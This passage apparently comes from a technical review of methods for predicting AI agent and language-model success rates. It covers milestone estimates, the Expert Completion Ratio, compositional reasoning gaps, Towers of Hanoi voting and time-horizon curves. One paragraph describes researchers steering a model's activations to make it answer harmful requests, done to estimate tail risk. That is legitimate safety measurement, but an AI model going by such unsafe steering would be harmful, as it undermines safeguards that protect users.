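If failures count as zero, the factor is nearly right for a rare useful message but only half the right size for a trivial step. The large underestimates in the ten tasks therefore probably come from long series of easy steps. If failures are left out, the formula overestimates rare steps, by a factor of about 59 in the last row. This overestimate doesn't depend on random order. Even position 16 gives a factor of 1/272, so a step that the model gets right once in 10,000 messages will be overestimated at least 37-fold whenever a useful message turns up. In a hard task, many easy steps could pull the estimate down while one very hard step pushes it up, but the ten tasks mostly tested the easy steps.

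### Why no conversion table can exist

Højmark and colleagues argue that no table can replace the formula and convert bits into accurate success rates. Their example has an easy task that needs few bits and a hard one that needs many. Trivial steps are then added to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each step adds at least one bit but barely changes the success rate. Eventually the two tasks have the same bit count, to within half a bit, but very different success rates, so a table can't give the right rate for both.

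The ten tasks come close to providing a real example. Converted back into bits, the estimates are about 7 bits for "agent script" and about 9 for "freon volume". The agent succeeded 3% of the time on "agent script" and 91% on "freon volume", even though "freon volume" apparently needed more help.

With a different prior, trivial steps would lower the estimate less. If the first position had a prior of 99%, eight trivial steps would give an estimate of 92%, and thirty would give 74%. Højmark and colleagues expect a new prior to help only slightly. Their expectation is reasonable because, when the list is in random order and failures count as zero, no prior that sums to one can give an average factor above the true share of useful messages. The average factor equals that share only if the first position gets all the weight. Every other choice by the expert then counts as a failure, and the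 method is the same as running the agent with no help.

Another fix is to subtract one bit per step, so that taking the first message counts as zero bits. This answers the "hello world" argument, which applies only to conversions that use the total number of bits and ignore the number of steps. It would also give 100% for "double then double", close to the observed 96%. But subtracting a bit doubles the factor at every step, including the hard ones. In the random-order case, a step with 10% useful messages would get an average factor of 16%. Over five such steps, the estimate would be about 12 times too high.

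A message's position in the list is also a poor guide to how often the model produces it. Suppose that at each of ten steps, 30% of the model's messages are the same correct message, and the other 70% are all different and wrong. The correct message will almost always be at the top of the list, so the refunded estimate is 100%, but without the expert the agent would succeed about six times in a million.

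### Counting the useful messages

The forum post proposed a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio, that measures this frequency directly. The model again writes several messages at each step, but the evaluator keeps duplicates. The expert counts how many messages make progress, then picks the best one to continue from. If three of ten make progress, the step's success rate is about 30%. The method then combines these rates using the milestone method's Bayesian formula, with a prior that leaves a slight chance of failure even when all ten messages are useful. A run that doesn't finish counts as 0%.

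| Task | Expert Completion Ratio | Observed, idealized grading | Observed, outcome-based grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.8% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 8.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 36.6% | 27% | 29% |
| Debugging program | 29.8% | 30% | 40% |
| Secret Santa | 36.4% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 36.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 23.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | 64.8% | 72% | 76% |
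| Food sales | 69.6% | 73% | 95% |
| Double then double | 98.4% | 96% | 96% |

The Expert Completion Ratio is a much better predictor than expert best-of-N. Its rank correlation with the observed rates is 0.84 under idealized grading and 0.77 under outcome-based grading. But the milestone estimates were closer on average, missing the idealized rates by 3.8 points and the outcome-based rates by 13.8, compared with 8.0 and 19.7 for the Expert Completion Ratio. Some of this error is probably noise, since there are only three runs per task and one unfinished run takes a third off the mean. The better match under idealized grading may also be because the expert had the planned route in mind and did not count messages that led somewhere else.

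The method assumes that a message the expert rejects would never have led to success. That was doubtful in 2024 and is more so now, because newer models are better at correcting their mistakes. A similar problem affects the training of process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Developers often label a step as correct if a model can reach the right answer from it, but *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that the model may have fixed a wrong step along the way. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) adds that these labels are less reliable when models reflect on their own work. *SCAN* (2025) notes that a model's potential to finish from a step differs significantly from whether the step is correct. The success rate depends on that potential, but an expert who marks steps as right or wrong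 is judging correctness.

The estimate also assumes that all the useful messages at a step leave the agent equally likely to complete the task. But the expert continues from the best one, so later steps tend to look easier than they would be for the agent alone. This raises the estimate, while rejecting messages that the agent could have recovered from lowers it. The estimate could therefore closely match the observed success rate on one task because the two errors cancel.

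The test again includes only one difficult task, "agent script". The team said it wanted to try more low-probability tasks, but measuring their true success rates was too expensive. Three runs would also be too few to estimate such low probabilities with this method. If a task has two steps and 5% of possible messages at each step are useful, the true success rate is one in 400. An expert choosing from ten messages per step would get past both steps only 16% of the time, so all three runs would fail 59% of the time. More runs would fix this, but the expert has to read every message, up to 300 in a 30-step run.

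### Weights that a program can compute

In the later paper, Højmark and colleagues do not mention the Expert Completion Ratio and instead recommend methods from rare-event sampling. Other researchers have since applied some of these methods to language models, but to estimate the probability of harmful outputs rather than of success on agent tasks.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling with the correct weight. They alter a model's internal activations to make it more willing to answer harmful requests, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They can calculate this weight because both versions assign an exact probability to every answer. For most of 313 harmful requests,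 estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Nobody can calculate q(x) for a human expert's choices, because the expert doesn't provide such probabilities.

Even with the right weights, the altered model has to reach the event by the routes the original model would take. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely takes one of these routes, the few samples from it get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. An expert with a fixed idea of how to solve the task would create the same problem.

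Weighted ensemble sampling, which Højmark and colleagues suggested, avoids calculating q(x). In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses from the original model, each with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, a program groups the unfinished responses by how promising they look. It copies responses in groups that have few, drops some from crowded groups, and divides each group's total probability among the responses now in it. The final estimate is the combined probability of the responses that reach the event.

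Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. Poor grouping only makes it noisier. The program could therefore group runs using an expert's opinion of which ones look promising, and a wrong opinion would waste samples without biasing the result.

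## Two-part problems with separately scored parts

The milestone estimates for the ten agent tasks were all too low when only the final answer counted, partly because agents can skip milestones. For chained two-question problems, the product of a model's scores on the two questions is often too high an estimate of how often it solves the pair. These problems are also the simplest test of the product rule. Models can answer them quickly and grading is mostly automatic, so researchers can measure success rates on each part and on the combined problem for hundreds of problems.

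*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats the rule as a property that a good reasoning model should have. If the model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and an unrelated one 70% of the time, it should answer both correctly 56% of the time.

### Compositional GSM

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, built two-part problems by chaining questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths questions. The answer to the first question becomes a variable, X, in the second. In one pair, the first question asks how many female unicorns live in Scotland, and the answer is 6. The second says that Peter's locker is X cubic inches and asks for the size of Timothy's, which works out to eight times as large, or 48 cubic inches.

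Each model took three tests of 1,200 items: the original questions, the second questions with the correct value of X filled in, and the chained pairs. The reasoning gap compares the three scores:

Reasoning gap = S_comp − S1 × S2

S1 and S2 are the scores on the separate questions, and S_comp is the score on the pairs. A model that scores 90% on each set should solve 81% of the pairs. If it solves 70%, its gap is −11 points.

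S2 is a success rate from a prepared state, because the model is given the answer to the first question. The gap therefore tests whether the model does as well on the second question when it has to work out that answer itself. It also tests whether the first question stays as easy when the second is in the same prompt.

Most of the 2024 models scored below the product, and the gap was largest for small, cheap and maths-specialised models. In four model families, the cheaper version did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the expensive one on the original questions, but its gap was 2 to 12 times larger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for maths, scored over 80% on a benchmark of high-school competition problems but solved fewer than 60% of the grade-school pairs. These models are long out of date, so the sizes of their gaps are weak evidence about current models.

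In one experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 on GSM8K solutions. Its score on ordinary GSM8K questions kept rising, but its score on the pairs rose for the first 100 training steps and had fallen by step 400. An evaluator who looked only at the ordinary questions would have wrongly predicted steady improvement on the pairs.

Hosseini and colleagues tested several possible causes. Most models did about equally well on the second questions despite their new numbers, which suggests that memorisation of GSM8K was not the cause. Several models got the first question wrong more often when the second was also in the prompt, typically because they overlooked a detail such as the word "each". Some also struggled with the second question after answering the first correctly. An unrelated first question did little harm, so the difficulty came mainly from having to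 use the earlier answer.

A later stage can therefore be easier for an agent that starts from a prepared state than for one that has done the earlier work itself, even when that work is correct. When this happens, the milestone estimate is too high.

### AgentCoMa

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap on problems that mix two kinds of reasoning. Each of the 180 test problems requires a commonsense choice followed by one arithmetic operation. In an example from the development set, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the model must work out how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment, which is 5. The separate commonsense question asks which items are electrical, and the maths question names those items and asks for the total.

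The team tested 61 openly available models and reported detailed results for 16. On average, these 16 answered both separate questions correctly for 80% of problems, but the combined question for only 51%. Across all 61 models, the medians were about 75% and 42%.

| Group | Both steps right separately | Combined question right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 instruction-tuned models | 82% | 55% | 27 points |
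| 5 reasoning models trained on worked examples | 79% | 51% | 28 points |
| 5 reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning | 78% | 46% | 32 points |
| Non-expert humans | 79% | 83% | −4 points |

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did no better than the others. The groups contain models of different sizes, so the small differences between groups mean little. Size seems to matter more, since the difference was 17 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 35 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

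Length accounts for roughly a quarter of the 29-point gap. The commonsense questions are shorter than the combined ones, so Alazraki and colleagues added the irrelevant numbers back in. Average accuracy on them fell from 88% to 81%, which lowers the product of the two steps' accuracies to about 73%.

Changing the prompt hardly reduced the gap. When models wrote and answered their own follow-up questions, it was still 27 points. Putting the maths step first did not remove it either, though that test used one model and 30 problems. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 77% and 70% on the separate steps, which predicts 54% on the combined problems, but it scored 37%.

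The team also examined neuron activity in some of the models. In two of them, the neurons most active on the combined question overlapped by 39% and 54% with those for the maths step, but only by 3% and 10% with those for the commonsense step. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the models treat the problem as pure maths, perhaps because mixed problems are rare in their training data. The overlap fits this explanation but does not show that the low overlap with the commonsense step causes the errors.

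Another possible cause is that the separate questions reveal a necessary step. A model asked "Which of the floors can be mopped?" can tell that it has to make a choice. When it is asked the combined question, "How many square metres of floor do you mop?", it has to notice for itself that carpet doesn't count, and neither separate score measures whether it does. The prompts did include two worked examples of combined problems, which should have made the pattern clearer. Asking an agent for an answer at each milestone carries the same risk.

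### Averages over unlike problems

The reasoning-gap formula multiplies two averages, which can give the wrong prediction even if a model combines the parts perfectly. Suppose a model always gets both parts right on half the problems and always gets both wrong on the other half. Its average on each part is 0.5, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.25 on the combined problems, but the true rate is 0.5.

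The product can also be too high. If the model can do only the first part of half the problems and only the second part of the other half, the product is again 0.25 but the true rate is zero. In general, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two success rates, which is positive when the same problems are hard on both parts. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out sales tax, similarly notes that accuracy on whole cases rises above the product of its five subtask accuracies when errors cluster on the same hard cases. It can fall below the product when errors are spread out or arise in the handover between subtasks.

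Alazraki and colleagues avoided this trap by counting the problems on which a model got both steps right. They did the same for Bamboogle, an older benchmark of two-step factual questions. For the same 16 models, the table compares their counts with the product of each model's two averages.

| Benchmark | Product of the two averages | Both steps right on the same problem | Combined question right |
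|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCoMa | 79.6% | 79.8% | 51.1% |
| Bamboogle | 48.3% | 52.9% | 51.9% |

Judged by the product, the models seem to have done 3.6 points better than expected on Bamboogle's combined questions, but the problem-by-problem count shows that they did one point worse. On AgentCoMa, the two predictions are almost identical, so averaging explains none of the gap.

Averaging also causes only a small error when scores are high. A model that gets 95% of the problems right on each part must get both parts right on at least 90% of them, even if it never misses both parts of the same problem. If it solves only 75% of the combined problems, averaging can't fully explain the shortfall. Milestone estimates calculated from benchmark-wide averages mix easy and hard tasks, but an estimate for a single task does not.

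Another mistake is to select the problems where a model got both parts right separately and count every failure on the combined question as a failure to combine the parts. If a model gets each part right 90% of the time, and its errors are random and independent, it will still fail 19% of these combined questions. It solves the other 81%, as the product of its accuracies on the two parts predicts, so its gap is zero. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found failures of this kind in up to 18% of cases, a rate that chance errors alone could produce.

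*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) measured part of this effect in small open models, using questions about dates and the order of events. It counted a question only if the model got each underlying fact right under several rewordings. This stricter filter removed 15–44% of the questions that a single check on each part would have kept. It lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5–9.8 percentage points, but much of the failure remained.

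### Counting several attempts

Repeated attempts can also make separate part scores overstate end-to-end success. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* illustrates this with two parts that each have a 0.5 chance of success. With two separate attempts at each part, the chance of solving a given part at least once is 0.75, so the chance of solving both is 0.5625. With two attempts at the whole problem, however, a single run must solve both parts. Each run does so with probability 0.25, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.4375. The difference comes from cases where one run solves only the first part and the other solves only the second.

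The error grows when success is rare. If each part has a 1% chance and the model gets ten attempts, multiplying the two pass@10 scores gives 0.91%, while the true pass@10 for the whole problem is 0.10%. When success rates are small, the product is about k times too high. An evaluator should therefore multiply the one-attempt rates and then convert the result to k attempts. The larger figure is right only if the agent can recognise a correct first part, save it and use its remaining attempts on the second.

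Converting afterwards still goes wrong if the one-attempt rate is an average over problems of differing difficulty. The same paper tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 250 pairs of unrelated maths problems. The model got both answers right in a single run for 19.6% of the pairs and in at least one of eight runs for 36.8%. If every pair had a 19.6% chance per run, eight runs would have solved about 83%. Even 128 runs solved only 38.4%. Some pairs were evidently easy for the model and others nearly impossible, at least within the test's limit on answer length. The sampling settings also differed between the single-run test and the multiple-run tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

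### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of compositional GSM or AgentCoMa on the leading models of 2026. Alazraki and colleagues ran preliminary tests on eight closed models from OpenAI and Google, some on only 60 problems. Combined scores ranged from 28% to 72%. One model scored 94% and 98% on the separate steps but 67% on the combined problems. Another scored 72% and 76% on the steps and 68% on the combined problems, well above the 55% predicted by multiplying its two step scores.

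*APIFlow-Bench* again provides the closest evidence for current models. For chains of two segments, the predicted success rate averaged 84.3% and the observed rate averaged 84.4%. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the product was much too high in some test environments and much too low in others, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

Letting a model write out its reasoning reduces some gaps. Yu and colleagues found that it cut the remaining failures by a factor of three to five. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested four models that take spoken input. Instructions to work step by step improved all four on factual questions but made two worse at maths. One model's maths score rose 42 points, mostly because it put its answers in the required format more often. When a language model graded the answers instead, the instructions barely changed that model's score.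 Grading errors also inflated the gap in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026). Models solved the steps of a maths problem but not the whole in 33–48% of groups of related problems. Removing grading errors lowered this to 24–37%.

The training method may matter as much as the age of the model. Yu and colleagues compared three models that reliably knew nearly the same share of facts, between 88% and 90%. On two-fact questions that passed the filter, Qwen3-8B, which they class as trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers, failed none of 17. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3, which learned by imitating written reasoning, failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, and zero failures in 17 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 20%. Still, the range from 0% to 47% is too wide for one correction factor to fit all three models. To find the right factor for each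 model, an evaluator would have to measure its combined success rate, which nobody can do on the hardest tasks.

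## Long tasks predicted from single-step success

A long task can require using the result of one step in the next hundreds of times, compared with once in a two-part problem. The evidence suggests that single-step success can predict success on a long task if every step starts from a checked input. If the agent builds on its own earlier output, the prediction is often wrong, and in the most controlled experiment it was much too high.

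An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps in a row with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If its success rate per step falls to 98% halfway through, the probability of completing all 100 is 0.99^50 × 0.98^50, or about 22%. An evaluator who had tested only early steps would still predict 37%.

Small errors in the measured step success rate also grow with task length. If an evaluator tests 1,000 single steps and sees 10 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the predicted success rate on the 100-step task ranges from 16% to 62%. If the step success rate p is constant, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That length is 34 steps when p is 98%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

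### The accuracy law

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* proposes this arithmetic as a law for reasoning models. If a question takes κ elementary steps, each succeeds independently at the same rate, and one failure spoils the answer, then accuracy A falls exponentially:

A = exp(−λκ)

Here λ depends on the model, and κ is the smallest number of steps that solves the question. Nobody can calculate κ for most questions, so the paper tests two consequences of the law. Accuracy should fall as a question requires more steps, and accuracy on a set of unrelated questions answered together should equal the product of the accuracies on each one.

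For the first test, the researchers wrote 40 question templates in maths, science, language and code, with 30 versions of each. Version N repeats an operation, such as updating a matrix, N times. Across ten open models, the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the logarithm of accuracy was between −0.87 and −0.98. This is good evidence that more repetitions lower accuracy, but not that the fall is exponential, because a rank correlation only measures how consistently accuracy falls. A model that lost one percentage point with each repetition would have a rank correlation of −1, even though its decline was linear.

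The second test used 250 pairs of maths questions from different subjects. For each pair, the researchers compared the log accuracy on the combined question with the sum of the log accuracies on the two separate questions. They then divided the total difference by the total of those sums, so a model that follows the product rule exactly should score zero. The ten models scored between 0.69 and 2.37, and the paper concludes that current models break the rule.

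That conclusion may be too strong, because each accuracy came from only eight samples. By a rough calculation, a model that obeyed the rule exactly would score about 0.65 from sampling noise alone if it had an 80% chance of getting each question right, and about 1.2 if it had a 95% chance. Much of the deviation could be noise. The score also doesn't show whether the product was too high or too low.

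### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) predicted success on a million-step task from single-step tests, then ran the whole task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, where one reasoning model wrote out the whole solution, success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

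Meyerson and colleagues made a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call.

To estimate the error rate, the team took a random sample of moves, worked out the correct position before each one, and asked several models for the next move. Each model's error rate changed little as the number of disks increased. The team chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because it was the cheapest proprietary model for the reliability they wanted. Its error rate was roughly one in 1,000 when its responses were short.

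At that rate, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero, so the system takes votes. It keeps asking for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The prediction for the whole task is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. With an error rate of one in 1,000, it gives:

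| Required lead (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Predicted success over 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | effectively 0% |
| 2 | about 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The team wanted at least a 95% chance of success and calculated that this required a lead of three. By their formula, that lead is enough at any error rate up to about one in 275. Voting therefore makes the prediction much less sensitive to small errors in the measured step rate.

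The full task was run once, and every move was right. One success is weak evidence for a prediction of 95%, since a system with a 50% success rate would produce it half the time. The million votes inside the run are a better test. As the theory predicts, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of voting.

The votes were not fully independent, however. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the team accepted very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such responses reduced these shared errors, and the system discarded them in the full run. Even so, one move took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the team published for that move, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

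The team had checked for shared errors beforehand by running the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. But at one error per 1,000 moves, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check rules out only errors that often recur on the same move.

A single move that the model usually gets wrong can make this kind of prediction far too high. Suppose that on one of the million moves, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60%. This barely changes the average error rate, but the right answer would win that vote 23% of the time, so the success rate for the whole task would fall from 99.9% to 23%. A random sample of 10,000 moves has about a 1% chance of including that move.

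### Why the moves were nearly independent

The million-move prediction depended on how the team set up the task. Each move had its own model call, so the model never saw its earlier reasoning or a long history of moves, and confusion in one response could not carry over to the next.

The team also knew the correct position before every move. A run succeeds only if every position is correct, so a successful run passes through exactly the positions the team tested. The prepared states are therefore identical to the reached states, and the transport assumption holds by construction.

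Every prompt gave the same strategy. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk. Each move is therefore almost the same small problem, whether the puzzle has six disks or twenty. This probably explains why the error rate was stable.

This strategy also removes the need to work out what to do next, which is the main difficulty in many agent tasks. Meyerson and colleagues present the experiment as a test of carrying out a known plan. An evaluator testing whether an agent can break into a server usually can't give the agent a rule that produces the right action at every step, or list the correct state before each step.

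### Steps that build on the agent's own output

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) also gave models the whole plan, but each model kept its own history. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The team tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without extended reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, it would have had a 50% chance of completing 69 turns. Falling below 50% by turn 15 implies an average success rate of at most about 95% per turn.

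Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an early error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. They suspected that the model might cope badly with a long history, or that mistakes in the history might lead it to make more.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The drop was smaller for larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But all models, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors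 in the history increased, an effect the team calls self-conditioning.

A correct history is a prepared state. If an evaluator used such a history to test a large model at turn 100, with no extended reasoning, they would find almost no errors and predict a high success rate on the later steps. But in a real run, the first mistake makes further ones more likely. This doesn't matter for a task that allows no mistakes, because the run has already failed. If the agent could still recover, the evaluator would overestimate how well it works after a mistake. Long histories also lower accuracy, even without mistakes, so a rate measured on the first few steps can be too high for both kinds of task.

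Other experiments with the same task also suggest that the trouble comes from what the model carries forward. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added two new numbers each time. When they received the numbers directly but had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly fell. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped considerably. Meyerson and colleagues did something similar with the Towers of Hanoi, and it works in both cases because the latest state contains everything the model needs. It would often hurt a coding agent, which may need to remember why it changed a file an hour earlier.

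Reasoning models did not show self-conditioning. With extended reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains these models to produce the right answer rather than continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removed earlier reasoning from the history, so the model had to work out each turn without it. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, and asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results.

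Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers correctly at least 80% of the time. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers at that success rate, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are all 2025 models. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error per 10,000 additions. An evaluator who tested it on 1,000 single additions would probably have seen no errors, and could not have told a limit of 2,000 steps from one of 200,000.

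Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic agent tasks because people can disagree about whether a step was right. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But agents on such tasks can notice and repair their mistakes, whereas a single error in a running total counts as failure.

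### A constant failure rate

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, but evaluators can measure how long they take people. METR timed human experts on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated each agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results:

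S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and S is its chance of success. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

Under the constant-rate model, the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. The constant-rate model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The check is limited because METR reads both lengths off a fitted curve.

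Ord also drew his curve over the data for six agents. It looked about as good as METR's curve overall, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not run a formal test. His model clearly underestimated the human experts' success on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, from which the model predicts 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

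In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the constant rate was probably wrong. He had seen a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1. The estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had longer time horizons but similar values of k.

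This seems to contradict the finding by Sinha and colleagues that errors become more frequent during a run. But METR's data compare short tasks with long ones and do not show when in a run an agent fails. The failure rate could appear to fall just because tasks differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks of each length and four hours on the rest. It will complete 55% of one-hour tasks. A constant rate across the set would predict 9% for four-hour tasks, but the agent will complete 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The failure rate therefore appears to decline as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

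METR uses a logistic curve, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gives a typical slope of 0.6, so the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time the task length doubles. It excludes benchmarks where the odds rise less than 1.28-fold per doubling for more than half of the models, because length predicts success too weakly on them. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a given time horizon, using k = 0.6 for the Weibull curve.

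| Task length | Constant rate | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |

Ord reports that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but he leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori. The data do not show which curve is correct, and the choice matters most for very short and very long tasks. For a task 100 times as long as the horizon, the logistic curve predicts one success in about 55 attempts, the Weibull curve one in about 59,000, and the constant-rate curve practically none.

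## Maths problems tried with increasing help

When a model fails a problem, an evaluator can reveal part of the solution and see whether the model then succeeds. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* did this with 354 maths problems and six models, in a test called OracleLadder. The right help let every model solve more problems. When one model solved a problem only with help, a closely related model was also far more likely to be able to solve it alone than when the first model failed even with help. But the results do not show how to estimate a model's probability of success without help from its success with help.

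### The levels of help

For each problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking read the reference solution and wrote a roadmap of milestones, each a small question with a checkable answer. In one problem, a man covers 60 km by train and bicycle in an hour and a half. In a roadmap for this problem, the milestones are to write an equation for the travel time, factor it, and then find the whole numbers that fit.

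Each model tried every problem eight times with no help, eight times with the roadmap, and eight times with the roadmap and the correct milestone answers. It also tried each milestone eight times as a separate problem. The roadmap leaves out the last step, in which the model combines the milestones, because that step gives the answer to the problem. Software graded the answers, and a problem or milestone counted as solved if at least one of the eight attempts was right.

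Any extra text might help a model just by making it work more carefully, so the team added three controls. One gave the roadmap from a different problem, another gave generic advice to break the problem into steps, and the third gave the correct roadmap with wrong answers.

The models were Qwen3-8B-Base, two versions of it that the team trained further by reinforcement learning, and three larger open models. The team rewarded OutcomeRL only for correct final answers, and MilestoneRL for milestones as well. The table shows how many of the 354 problems each model solved. The last two columns give the share of problems where the model solved every milestone alone but did not solve the whole problem at any level of help.

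| Model | No help | Roadmap | Roadmap and answers | Any level | Milestones solved, problem never solved | Same, without flagged grading errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76 | 107 | 121 | 152 | 48% | 37% |
| OutcomeRL | 106 | 135 | 133 | 170 | 44% | 33% |
| MilestoneRL | 96 | 123 | 140 | 165 | 47% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 161 | 183 | 194 | 214 | 33% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 94 | 100 | 126 | 48% | 37% |
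| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 143 | 169 | 163 | 183 | 35% | 25% |

With the correct roadmap, each model solved 22 to 42 more problems. With a roadmap for a different problem or with generic advice, the change ranged from 20 fewer to 9 more, so the gain came mainly from information about the problem itself.

The team saw a larger effect on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. With its extended reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B, the chat version of the small model, failed 38 of the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025 in all four screening attempts. It then tried those 38 under every condition.

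| Help given | Problems solved, out of 38 | Correct attempts, out of 304 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 (1%) |
| Roadmap from another problem | 5 | 7 (2%) |
| Generic advice | 5 | 7 (2%) |
| Correct roadmap | 17 | 74 (24%) |
| Correct roadmap, wrong answers | 14 | 65 (21%) |
| Correct roadmap and answers | 15 | 84 (28%) |

Most of the benefit came from having the right intermediate questions. The model did nearly as well when the answers to those questions were wrong as when they were right.

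### What the unsolved problems contained

The team calls it a composition gap when a model solves every milestone alone but fails the whole problem at every level of help. This was the largest of the team's five failure categories for all six models, at 33–48% of problems. It is stricter than the shortfall on two-part problems, because these models failed even with the intermediate answers in the prompt.

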